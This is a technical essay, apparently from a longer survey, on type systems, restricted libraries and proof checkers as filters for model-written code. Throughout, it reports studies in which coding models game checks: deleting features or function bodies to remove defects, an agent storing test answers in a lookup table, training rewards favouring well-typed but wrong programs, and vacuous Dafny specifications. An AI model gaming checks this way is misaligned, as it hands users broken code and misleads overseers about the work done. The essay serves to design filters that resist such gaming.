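Models write loose types even when nobody has asked them to satisfy a checker. In *Prompt Less, Infer More*, Oh, Pradel and Oh (2026) removed the type annotations from 12 Python projects and had three models restore them. The models wrote 82.3% more bare `Any` annotations (`Any` works much like TypeScript's `any`) through the coding assistant Aider than through SALT, a system that first infers as many types as it can by analysing the code. In 66.7% of the places where Aider's output had `Any`, the developers had written something else. A count of type errors would largely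 have missed this, because with two of the three models, the annotations from Aider and SALT caused almost the same number of errors (925 and 911 with one, 997 and 1,012 with the other).

Suppression comments can make the compiler's verdict uninformative even when they are used honestly, because the verdict leaves out the errors they suppress. In *AgenticTyper*, Pohle (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 add type checking to two old JavaScript projects with 81,000 lines of code, in which the TypeScript compiler initially reported 633 errors. The agents had to leave the programs' behaviour unchanged and suppress any error they could not resolve without changing it. After 20 minutes and $25 of usage, the compiler reported no errors, but the code contained 409 suppression comments. Pohle counted 383 of these as necessary and 26 as avoidable, for example where an agent had suppressed an error in several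 places instead of once at its source. The comments either marked a bug for a person to review or explained why valid code did not fit the types.

*AdaTrans* (2026) reports that models frequently use `unsafe` or raw pointers when the Rust compiler's ownership check rejects their code, and attributes this to the many unsafe programs in their training data. The largest count is from the port of Bun, whose *Rust codebase audit* (2026), labelled "AI generated", found 13,365 unsafe blocks before the release, about 9,300 of which could become safe code.

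Most of these blocks are not evidence of cheating. Sumner had asked for Rust that looked like a direct transcription of the Zig code, and planned to reduce the use of `unsafe` later. The audit attributes two thirds of the blocks to performance, the transcription from Zig, and the boundary with C code. Its first recommended step is to correct functions that the compiler treats as safe but that are wrong, which would not lower the count. Counting escape hatches therefore gives only a rough idea of how much of the guarantee remains.

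The number of unsafe lines also depends on how the model is used. In *LLM4C2Rust* (2026), GPT-4-Turbo's first Rust translation of the C program `split` had 114 unsafe lines. A later version, for which the model retrieved reference material, had one.

### The right type and the wrong program

A program can pass with no escape hatch at all and still ignore the task. Suppose a model has to add up a list of prices in OCaml, and its first draft adds each price directly to a running sum. The checker rejects the draft because a price is a record and not a number. The shortest edit that passes is to add `.amount`:

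```ocaml
type price = { amount : int; currency : string }

let total (prices : price list) =
  List.fold_left (fun sum p -> sum + p.amount) 0 prices
```

The function now has type `price list -> int`, and it adds euros to yen. The edit removed the type error, which was a sign that adding prices needs some thought.

Training can make such edits a habit. In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Tests are the usual source of scores for code, but early in training almost every attempt may fail them, and if all attempts get the same score the model has nothing to learn from. *RLPF* (2026) therefore also grades the failures:

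| Failed attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| contains no program | −0.05 |
| does not compile | 0 |
| compiles but does not run successfully | 0.05 |
| runs but gives a wrong answer | 0.10 |

A wrong program thus gets a higher reward if it compiles. Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, proposes a reward that depends partly on how each edit changes the errors that compilers and type checkers report. The number of errors falls whether an agent corrects the code, suppresses the error or deletes the line, so the other parts of the reward matter a lot. In Zhang's design, they include the safety of the edit. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends basing the reward on running the program whenever possible. It describes systems that add other signals but still rely mainly on the final tests.

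As part of their work on constrained decoding, Biagiola and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 32B with a reward of 1 for a TypeScript program that passed the constrainer's type check and 0 for any other. The reward did not depend on whether the program solved the task. They trained each model on the tasks where fewer than one in ten of its programs had passed, which made up about a quarter of each collection.

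During training, the share of Gemma 2 2B's HumanEval programs that passed this type check rose from 72% to 92%, while the share that solved the task fell from 35.7% to 32.8%. Both measurements are for programs generated without constrained decoding. The drop in solved tasks is 2.9 percentage points, although the paper's text gives it as 3.7. Biagiola and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward, which favoured well-typed programs that did not solve the task.

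The next table shows how the training affected the ordinary TypeScript compiler's usefulness as a filter. All figures are for programs written without constrained decoding, and the last two columns are ratios of figures in the other columns.

| Before → after training | Compiles | Correct | Correct among programs that compile | Wrong programs that the compiler rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, HumanEval | 91.8% → 97.9% | 35.7% → 32.8% | 39% → 34% | 13% → 3% |
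| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | 87.1% → 95.1% | 50.4% → 48.5% | 58% → 51% | 26% → 10% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, HumanEval | 98.1% → 98.6% | 82.3% → 82.0% | 84% → 83% | 11% → 8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, MBPP | 96.4% → 98.0% | 79.5% → 80.1% | 82% → 82% | 18% → 10% |

For the small model, r fell from 0.13 to 0.03 on HumanEval, so the compiler barely worked as a filter after training. Programs from the trained model that compiled were correct less often (34%) than unchecked programs from the untrained model (36%). The larger model hardly changed because nearly all its programs already compiled, leaving little for the reward to improve.

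The experiment is a mild case because a penalty for moving away from the original model limited how far the training could go, and because part of what the models learned was only to avoid valid TypeScript features that the constrainer does not support. If the reward were for types alone and there were no such penalty, nothing would favour a real solution over a well-typed program that does nothing, which is much easier to write.

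### Removing the code that fails

A model can remove a type error by deleting the function that contains it. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) has the best measurements of this kind of repair, but the checker in that study, which Wynter's company sells, enforces project rules rather than types. A typical rule is that code in the data layer must not import code from the website.

Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests, each of which added a small feature to one of ten open-source projects. Three Claude models then worked on every pull request five times in each of three set-ups, for 125 runs per model per set-up. In the first set-up, the models had to review the change and fix any problems it introduced without the checker's findings. In the other two, they received those findings, and one of these set-ups also had a check that reported the removal of a newly added file.

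| Runs in which the model removed the feature (of 125) | Alone | With findings | With findings and the deletion check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

The defect was usually in a file that the request had added, so deleting the file technically fixed the problem. Fable 5.1, the largest of the three models, did this most often. Working alone, it removed the defect in 80% of runs but repaired the code in only 45%. Sonnet 5.5 removed the defect in 72% and repaired the code in 47%. Measuring only whether the defect was gone would have ranked the two models in the wrong order. Fable 5.1 also deleted the feature in 5 of 25 runs on changes that had no defect.

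The deletion check mostly led agents to repair files instead of removing them, but it detected only missing or emptied files. Across all set-ups, Wynter found 21 Python repairs in which the agent kept the file but removed the behaviour, for instance by deleting a validator whose import broke a layering rule. The agents had no compiler, and 50 of the 851 repairs that Wynter examined did not compile. Nine of those were rewrites by Fable 5.1 in a single project, after the deletion check had stopped it from removing the file.

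A type checker catches some deletions. If other code still calls the deleted function, its name no longer has a type, and the program does not compile. But nothing calls a new feature yet, so an agent can delete it without causing an error. An agent can also keep a function but remove the code inside it, as some agents did early in the Bun port. In OCaml, a function body that only raises an exception passes the check whatever type the callers expect.

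### Deliberate exploits and ordinary failures

The word "cheating" fits few of these cases. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied the question using tests instead of types, giving coding agents 30 large tasks that ranged from a data-format parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that covered the required features one at a time, while hidden tests combined those features, as real use would. On every task, the agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. The worst gaps between visible and hidden results grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size.

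The most blatant exploit was in a task to write a C compiler. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" only looked up the answers, and it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. In the same run, the agent had written a real 7,900-line compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search software around the agent kept the lookup table because it scored higher. An automatic filter that picks the best-scoring of several candidates can therefore select an exploit that the model produced only once.

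Zhao and colleagues sorted the programs by hand and found that such exploits were rare. Far more often, the parts of a program worked separately but failed when combined. On a database task, for example, agents often wrote a separate piece of code for each kind of query. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its parts did not share information about the tables. Zhao and colleagues call any gap between the visible and hidden test scores "reward hacking", but they say most of it involves no intent to exploit the tests.

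Stronger models had smaller gaps in *SpecBench*, but in Wynter's study the largest model deleted the most features. These findings are compatible, because a more capable model makes fewer ordinary mistakes but may also be more likely to take a drastic shortcut when an instruction permits one.

For a type-checking filter, this means that banning escape hatches addresses the smaller part of the problem. A lookup table from text to text is well-typed, and so are two database functions that work separately but fail together. More tests help only sometimes. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler.

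### Banning escape hatches

Bans are still worthwhile, because they take little effort and restore the theorem. Haskell has the most thorough system, a GHC extension called Safe Haskell for compiling code that the user has no reason to trust. A module in Safe mode cannot import `unsafeCoerce` or `unsafePerformIO`, and any C function it declares must have a type that shows side effects. It can import only modules that meet the same conditions or that their authors have declared "Trustworthy". The Trustworthy label is necessary because much of the standard library uses unsafe operations internally. Inside a Safe module, code whose type shows no side effects has none, and the module cannot look inside data that another module keeps private.

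GHC does not verify that a module labeled "Trustworthy" is safe, and any module can carry the label, so a filter has to require Safe mode for everything the model writes. GHC also has an option to accept the label only from packages that the user has approved. Even in Safe mode, a program can still run forever, raise an exception, or, if its type permits side effects, delete files.

Scala, which is not a Hindley–Milner language, has a similar setting. *LACUNA* (2026), a design for agents that write typed Scala code, recommends it because code can bypass the types by looking up parts of a program by name at run time or by starting other programs. Without the setting, the paper advises treating the agent's code like any other untrusted code. LACUNA limits running time and other resources separately because types do not control them.

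A filter for Elm needs to ban almost nothing, because Elm has no function that converts a value to an arbitrary type, and application code exchanges data with JavaScript only through channels that check the incoming values. OCaml has nothing like Safe Haskell, so the filter itself must reject programs that use the `Obj` module, declare C functions, or read stored data with the `Marshal` module, which does not check the data's type.

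In Rust, the setting `forbid(unsafe_code)` makes the compiler reject every unsafe block in a crate, and code inside the crate cannot lift the ban. The setting does not cover libraries the crate uses. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) examines libraries that wrap C and C++ code in functions that look safe. These wrappers can contain memory errors that their callers cannot see. Language models were useful for auditing these libraries. Almost none of their reports were false, though separate audits found different bugs.

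TypeScript's strict settings reject a missing annotation that would otherwise become `any`, but they accept an explicit `any`. Rejecting those requires a separate style checker. Strict settings are also hard to add late. Pohle plans to turn them on only in a third phase, because they often force changes to the program's structure, and has not yet evaluated that phase.

Every ban also makes the filter reject some correct programs, and how many depends on the work. About 4,000 of Bun's unsafe blocks would have to stay, most of Pohle's suppressions were necessary, and a third of the `Any` annotations from Aider agreed with what the developers had written. Ordinary application code in OCaml, Haskell or Elm seldom needs an escape hatch, so a complete ban would reject few correct programs there.

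### Fixed interfaces and settings

A filter can also take some decisions away from the model. If the model cannot edit an OCaml program's interface file, deleting a function listed there or changing its type to an incompatible one causes a compile error.

Fixing a function's signature does not stop a model from writing an empty body or a lookup table, since both can have the required type. Similarly, code can satisfy a weak formal specification without doing what was intended. Elm's placeholder for unfinished code, `Debug.todo`, fits any type, but the compiler rejects it in an optimised build, so a filter should check that build.

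The compiler settings need the same protection. In Wynter's experiment, the agents could read the project's rule files but not change them. OCaml, Haskell and TypeScript let a source file change some of the checks that apply to it, so the filter has to reject code that does this, as well as lock the configuration file. It also has to run the final check on a clean copy of the project with its own settings and interface files.

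A model's statement that its code is safe is no substitute for checking the code with a compiler. In *LLM4C2Rust*, o3-mini often put `forbid(unsafe_code)` or a weaker version of it into its programs, yet it was among the less reliable models when the researchers checked the results with the Rust compiler. Its estimates of how much safer it had made the code were often too high.

Some tasks allow a much stricter comparison. Pohle's agents were supposed to add types and change nothing else, so after every edit a script removed the types from the new code and compared the remaining JavaScript with the original. An agent that deleted a function or altered a calculation to get rid of an error got an immediate warning. The method needs no tests, but it works only where the program's behaviour should not change.

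## Stronger guarantees from richer types and restricted libraries

Ordinary OCaml accepts `find_user`, which inserts a visitor's text directly into a database query, because names and queries have the same type. A library can give them different types. Unification treats the new type like any other basic type, so inference stays decidable and the model's code still needs no annotations.

### A type for safe queries

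Suppose a person writes this interface file:

```ocaml
(* db.mli *)
type column = Name | City
type query
val users_where : column -> string -> query
val run : query -> string list
```

Here `query` is an abstract type, which means that other files can use its name but cannot see its definition. The implementation defines it as a string:

```ocaml
(* db.ml *)
type column = Name | City
type query = string

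let escape s = String.concat "''" (String.split_on_char '\'' s)

let users_where column value =
  let c = match column with Name -> "name" | City -> "city" in
  "SELECT * FROM users WHERE " ^ c ^ " = '" ^ escape value ^ "'"

let run q = Driver.execute q
```

The function `escape` doubles every quotation mark, which is how SQL represents a quotation mark inside a string. `Driver.execute` stands for the library function that sends text to the database.

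If a model writes `Db.run ("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" ^ name ^ "'")`, type checking fails because `string` does not unify with `Db.query`. The version that passes is `Db.run (Db.users_where Db.Name name)`. If a visitor then enters `' OR '1'='1`, the program searches for a user with that name.

Only `users_where` creates queries. Other code can store them and pass them on, but every text that `run` sends to the database selects users by name or city, with the quotation marks in the search value doubled. This guarantee has four conditions:

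- The model's code uses no escape hatches. `Obj.magic` would turn any string into a query.
- The code can reach the database only through `Db`. A program that can call `Driver.execute` itself, or open its own network connection, doesn't need a `query`.
- The model cannot edit the two files. If it added `val of_string : string -> query` and a matching function, everything would still compile.
- `escape` is correct. The type checker does not verify this. By default, the database MySQL also gives the backslash a special meaning, so this version would be unsafe there.

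Restricting the library makes it less expressive. A program can't fetch the ten newest users until the library's author adds a function for it, so the filter rejects some good programs that plain OCaml would accept. The filter still accepts `Db.users_where Db.City name`, which searches the wrong column.

### Units, identifiers and access

The same method separates numbers that mean different things. The earlier call `discount 20 150` swapped a price and a percentage. Two declared types rule that out:

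```ocaml
type price = Price of int
type percent = Percent of int
let discount (Price p) (Percent d) = Price (p - p * d / 100)
```

A type parameter can serve as a label even if no data of that type exists. In this interface, `'c` stands for a currency:

```ocaml
module type MONEY = sig
  type 'c t
  type euro
  type yen
  val euro : int -> euro t
  val yen : int -> yen t
  val add : 'c t -> 'c t -> 'c t
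end
```

The checker rejects code that adds euros to yen, because the addition would require `euro` and `yen` to be the same type. It also rejects an order identifier where a user identifier is expected, because `user id` and `order id` are different types. F#, a relative of OCaml, has units built in and extends unification with their algebra, so metres times metres gives square metres. Type inference remains decidable with this extension.

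A label is only as reliable as the code that attaches it, since `euro` also accepts a plain number meant as yen. *TypePilot* (Sternfeld, Kucharavy and Dolamic, 2025) cites NASA's loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, when one component produced imperial units and another expected metric ones. Types could have caught this mismatch only if both components had shared them, because a plain number in a file has no unit label.

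Declared types can also replace text that represents a fixed set of cases. In *Position*, Mitchell and Shaaban (2025) give a TypeScript example in which a model adds the statuses "shipped" and "cancelled" to an online shop's orders but updates only some of the functions that depend on them. Their prototype, connected to the coding agent Claude Code, inserts a check that turns each forgotten case into a compile error. OCaml catches the same omissions without an inserted check if the status has a declared type, warning 8 is treated as an error, and the code has no catch-all case.

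Access to files or the network can be an explicit argument too. If code can write to the log only through a value of an abstract type `Log.t`, a function must get such a value before it can write. In OCaml, any code can bypass this restriction by calling `open_out` from the standard library. A filter therefore has to compile the model's code against a standard library without such functions, and forbid declarations of C functions, which could provide the same access.

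Even then, the type does not always show the access:

```ocaml
let make_square log = fun n -> Log.write log (string_of_int n); n * n
let square = make_square my_log
```

The function `square` has type `int -> int`, although it writes to the log on every call. The program gave `square` access to the log when it created the function, and OCaml's function types do not record that access.

### Permissions in the type

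Haskell records side effects in types, so a `square` function that also performed I/O would have the type `Int -> IO Int`. `IO` covers everything from reading a clock to deleting files, but a library can wrap it in an abstract type that offers only a few operations.

Scala, which is not a Hindley–Milner language, has a more precise experimental feature called capture checking. A capability is a value that gives access to a resource, such as an open file, and a function's type lists the capabilities the function holds. In Scala, `square` would have the type `Int ->{my_log} Int`, while `Int -> Int` would mean the function holds no capabilities.

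*LACUNA* uses this for agents whose code runs as soon as they have written it. A programmer puts a call such as `agent[Int]("count the overdue invoices")` into an ordinary program, and the following happens when the program reaches it:

1. The model receives the task, the required type, the surrounding source code, and the names and types of the available variables.
2. It writes a piece of Scala code.
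3. The compiler checks that code as if the programmer had written it at that point.
4. If the code passes, it runs and returns a value of the required type. If not, the model gets the error messages and tries again, up to a set limit.

The compiler checks each piece of code as a whole before any of it runs, and rejects undefined names, values of the wrong type and, with the right settings, incomplete pattern matches. In one example in *LACUNA*, the model's code would subtract 50 from an account balance of 100 and then return text where the program needs a number. The compiler rejects the code, so the balance stays at 100, whereas Python would have changed it before anyone noticed the mistake.

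Capture checking also limits what the code can do. Suppose a program grants a capability to access files within one block. The compiler accepts code that reads a file and returns its text, but rejects code that returns a function to read files later, because that function would still hold the capability after the block ends. A program can also put secret documents in a wrapper whose contents only functions without capabilities can process. A model run by an outside company can then write code that analyses a contract but cannot send the text anywhere.

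The results are mixed. On a benchmark of hard research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the pieces of code, and two thirds of the questions needed no retry. On 392 customer-service tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% with *LACUNA* and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. The difference is 14 percentage points, although the paper's abstract calls these results "on par". A weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had 89% of its code rejected in one part of the benchmark.

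In the security test, agents read data containing an attacker's instructions. The attacker succeeded in 8 of 1,898 trials, compared with 1 success against each of two earlier defences. The comparison includes no unprotected agent, so it doesn't show how many attacks the types stopped. Types cannot stop an attack that misuses access the task needs, for example by sending an email to the wrong person.

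### Asking models to use the type system

Programmers design all the types above before the model starts. Sternfeld and colleagues instead had models design the types, again in Scala.

The first experiment used Stainless, a tool that proves stated properties of programs in a restricted part of Scala. The tasks were to compute Fibonacci numbers and factorials and to test whether one list is part of another. None of the six open-weight models could reliably write code that Stainless accepted. They used Scala features that Stainless lacks and made syntax errors. One factorial program did pass, but only because the model had marked its main functions with `@library`, which tells Stainless not to verify them.

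Their system, TypePilot, omits the proofs. The model writes a program in one call, lists its vulnerabilities in a second, and rewrites it in a third, using Scala's types to help remove them. The researchers compared TypePilot with a plain prompt and with a single prompt that asked for safe code and suitable types. They manually checked the programs written by three coding models.

| Checks passed, three models together | Plain prompt | Prompt for safe types | TypePilot |
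|---|---|---|---|
| Edge cases, such as a negative age | 6 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Fully resists injection | 1 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 14 of 15 |

The improvement is large, but types may not account for all of it. TypePilot also gives the model a list of specific faults, and the experiment did not test that list without the instruction to use types. One of the 14 programs that resisted injection failed the check for compiling and working correctly. The models are now several generations old.

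One of the examples shows why a person should still review such types. The program's file search function accepts only a `Filename`, which another function creates after checking the text for unusual characters. But the model left the `Filename` constructor public, so other code can skip the check by writing `new Filename("../..")`. The type therefore does not give the same guarantee as `Db.query`, although it looks similar.

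### Conditions a solver can decide

A refinement type is a type with a logical condition attached. In Liquid Haskell, a tool that adds such types to Haskell, `{v:Int | v > 0}` is the type of integers greater than zero. GHC first infers the ordinary types, and Liquid Haskell then checks the conditions.

The function `newest` from the catalogue of undetected faults reads past the end of an array. A Haskell version for lists is `newest prices = prices !! length prices`, where `!!` looks up an element by position. Liquid Haskell gives this operator the type

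```haskell
xs:[a] -> {i:Int | 0 <= i && i < len xs} -> a
```

If n is the length of `prices`, the checker has to prove 0 ≤ n and n < n. The second is false, so the checker rejects the function. Changing the index to `length prices - 1` gives the conditions 0 ≤ n − 1 and n − 1 < n, and the first fails for an empty list. The function passes once its parameter has the type `{xs:[a] | len xs > 0}`. The checker then has to prove at each call that the list is not empty.

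Refinement types can also allow good programs that ordinary types would reject. OCaml rejected the first version of `clamp` because the sorting function's type did not record that sorting preserves length. A refinement type can record this, and the checker can then prove that the middle of three sorted numbers exists.

Checking stays decidable because conditions are written in a limited logic. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether such formulas can be true, always reaches an answer in this logic, though it may take exponential time. Conditions can combine equations and inequalities with "and", "or" and "not", and can add whole numbers or multiply them by constants, but they cannot multiply two variables or contain "for all". They can also mention functions such as `len`, but the solver uses only the rule that equal arguments give equal results, plus a few facts the tool supplies.

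Liquid Haskell also infers many conditions. It starts with a finite list of candidates, such as `v >= 0` and `v < len xs`, and provisionally assumes all of them wherever a condition is missing. It then deletes those that do not hold and repeats this until nothing changes. This must end because the list is finite. If the proof needs a condition that is not on the list, the tool rejects a correct program until the author writes it down.

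### Programs with proofs

Dafny, a language built for verification, does not impose these limits on the logic. Whoever writes a Dafny program states a precondition (`requires`) and a postcondition (`ensures`), and adds further statements inside the code to help the solver.

```dafny
method Triple(n: nat) returns (t: nat)
  ensures t == 3 * n
{
  t := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant i <= n && t == 3 * i
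  {
    t := t + 3;
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The loop invariant is a condition that holds before and after every iteration of the loop. Dafny proves that it holds at the start, when both variables are 0, and that each iteration preserves it. When the loop ends, i is at least n, and the invariant guarantees that i is at most n, so i equals n and t equals 3n. Dafny also proves that the loop ends.

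Without the invariant, Dafny would reject this correct program. Conditions can contain "for all" and recursive functions, so no solver can decide all of them, and Dafny limits how long its solver runs. A rejection can mean that the program is wrong, that an invariant is missing, or that the solver stopped without an answer.

Lean, a proof assistant, represents each theorem as a type and each proof as an expression of that type, so it checks a proof by type-checking it. Its type system is far richer than Hindley–Milner. The user has to supply the whole proof, with help from automatic tactics. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports that proofs in published projects are often three to ten times as long as the code. Until recently, the work of writing proofs restricted verification to critical software such as compilers and cryptography.

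### How well models write proofs

Models have become much better at this work. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (September 2025), GPT-5 was given a specification for each task and had to write the program and its proof. It solved 76% of 157 tasks in Dafny but only 31% in Verus, a verifier for Rust. In *VeriContest* (2026), a set of about a thousand programming-contest problems, the best model as of May 2026 wrote correct Rust code for 97.5% of the problems. When given both the code and the specification, it produced a valid Verus proof for only 13.8%.

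Five months later, in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported proofs for every problem. They translated the Rust programs and specifications into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check.

A better model explains only part of the better score, because *VeriContest* had allowed a single attempt, while the agents could test drafts in Lean as often as they liked. Serbanuta and colleagues also tested Opus 5.5 in the original Verus format on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It proved 18 at the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts, although the published Verus proofs may have been in its training data.

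A system that had proved or refuted all 189 tasks of an established benchmark did less well on new statements in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026). It proved 52.7% of 2,000 newly generated statements about translated Rust programs within 30 minutes each. It did best on edge cases, proving 84.1%, and worst on explicit contracts, proving 31.0%.

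The proof task in *VeriContest* and the two studies in Lean gave the model the program. A filter for model-written code requires the model to write both the program and the proof, as GPT-5 did in 2025. Three studies from mid-2026 tested newer models on this. *P³* (2026) used tasks in Lean, *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) used contest problems in Dafny, and *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) used entire repositories in Lean. All three gave the model the specification.

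| Task | Model | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Single functions, two benchmarks (*P³*) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% and 48% |
| Tasks from software libraries (*P³*) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Contest problems (Breen and colleagues) | GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% |
| Entire repositories (Ye and colleagues) | GPT-5.5 | 27 of 43 |

Newer models would probably do better on all of these. In the repository test, GPT-5.5 proved 87% of the individual specifications, but a repository failed if even one specification was unproved. Complete solutions contained about twice as much proof text as incomplete ones, mostly in lemmas that several proofs shared.

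A proof covers only what the specification mentions. Breen and colleagues translated 127 verified programs for easy and medium problems into Python and ran the original contest tests. None gave a wrong answer, but 89 ran out of time or memory. The specifications didn't limit time or memory, so a slow program that was easy to verify was as good as a fast one. The translation also caused some of the slowness.

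### Specifications that prove too little

When a proof checker is the filter, mistakes can move from the code to the specification. Tan found this while training Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, to write Dafny programs for given specifications. The reward was 1 if Dafny verified the program, 0.1 if the program only compiled, and 0 if the model had changed the specification or used an escape hatch. During training, the average reward on tasks held back for testing rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

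Tan then examined the saved answers to five of these tasks. One was a packing problem whose specification required only that the result not be negative. The model's program was

```dafny
result := 0;
```

This program satisfies the specification without addressing the problem. In another task, the specification contained a helper function that computed the remaining area of a farm, and the model simply called it.

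The packing program is useless, whereas the farm program returns the right area and would satisfy a user. But the farm program shows little about the model's ability to program or prove anything. Five tasks are also too few to show how much of the reward came from specifications like these.

For the next experiments, Tan used a larger collection and had Claude Opus 4.5 grade each task for specification accuracy, leaked solutions and difficulty. Filtering by these grades left 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. A new training run on them never got above 0.247. When the model could use Dafny's error messages and try up to four times, training raised the share of verified programs from 9.7% to 31.1%.

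A model that writes its own specification can pass verification even more easily. The postcondition `ensures true` holds for every program, and the precondition `requires false` excludes every input, so either one leaves nothing to prove. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications, gives both a reward of zero. Without this rule, a trivial specification that verifies could score higher than a serious attempt that fails to verify.

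Models also write empty specifications when they are not rewarded for doing so. For *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues rebuilt an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny and translates them to Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for HumanEval, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. Dafny had proved that these programs terminate and avoid errors such as out-of-range indexes, but not that they compute the right result. The example in the prompt had no postcondition either, so the model was following the prompt.

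In the researchers' own system, every verified program had a postcondition that referred to a separate specification, but 11.5% of these programs on one set of Rust tasks and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests.

Locking the text of a specification is not always enough. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) gives the example of a theorem stating that a number is the greatest element of a set. If the proof file redefines "greatest element" to mean any element, the theorem looks the same but is much weaker. A filter must therefore also check the definitions that the specification uses. Of the specifications that GPT-5.5 left unsolved, Ye and colleagues' safeguards of this kind rejected 14% because the agent had tried to cheat.

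Some faulty specifications are easy to detect by running them on examples to see whether they accept correct results and reject wrong ones. This test would have immediately exposed the faulty specification in the packing task. Ye and colleagues also let agents prove that no program could satisfy a specification, which revealed errors that human reviewers had missed. Neither method shows that a specification covers everything the user wants, so people still reviewed every specification.

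Sometimes the specification is as hard to get right as the code. A full specification of `is_leap`, for example, is the calendar rule itself. Someone who believes that every fourth year is a leap year will make the same mistake in the specification and the code, and the proof will succeed.

### What each level proves

| | Who writes the specification | Does checking always halt? | What acceptance proves | What is still trusted |
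|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindley–Milner types | nobody has to | yes | no type errors | the checker and the types of built-in operations |
| Abstract types and a restricted library | the library's author | yes | protected values come only from the listed functions | those functions, and a locked interface and build |
| Permission types, as in Scala | whoever grants the access | in practice | the code uses only the access it was given | the code behind each capability, and the choice of what to grant |
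| Refinement types in Liquid Haskell | the author of each function or library | yes, within the limited logic | the stated conditions hold | the conditions and the solver |
| Dafny | the author or user of each method | only with a time limit | the postcondition holds for every permitted input | the specification, the solver and the compiler |
| Lean | the author of each theorem | in practice, once the proof exists | the theorem | the statement, its definitions, Lean's kernel and any translation from another language |

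The levels also differ in how often somebody has to write a specification. One person can write `db.mli` in an afternoon, and it protects every query in every program that uses it. In Dafny, each new method needs its own postcondition, and somebody has to check that the postcondition describes what the user wanted.
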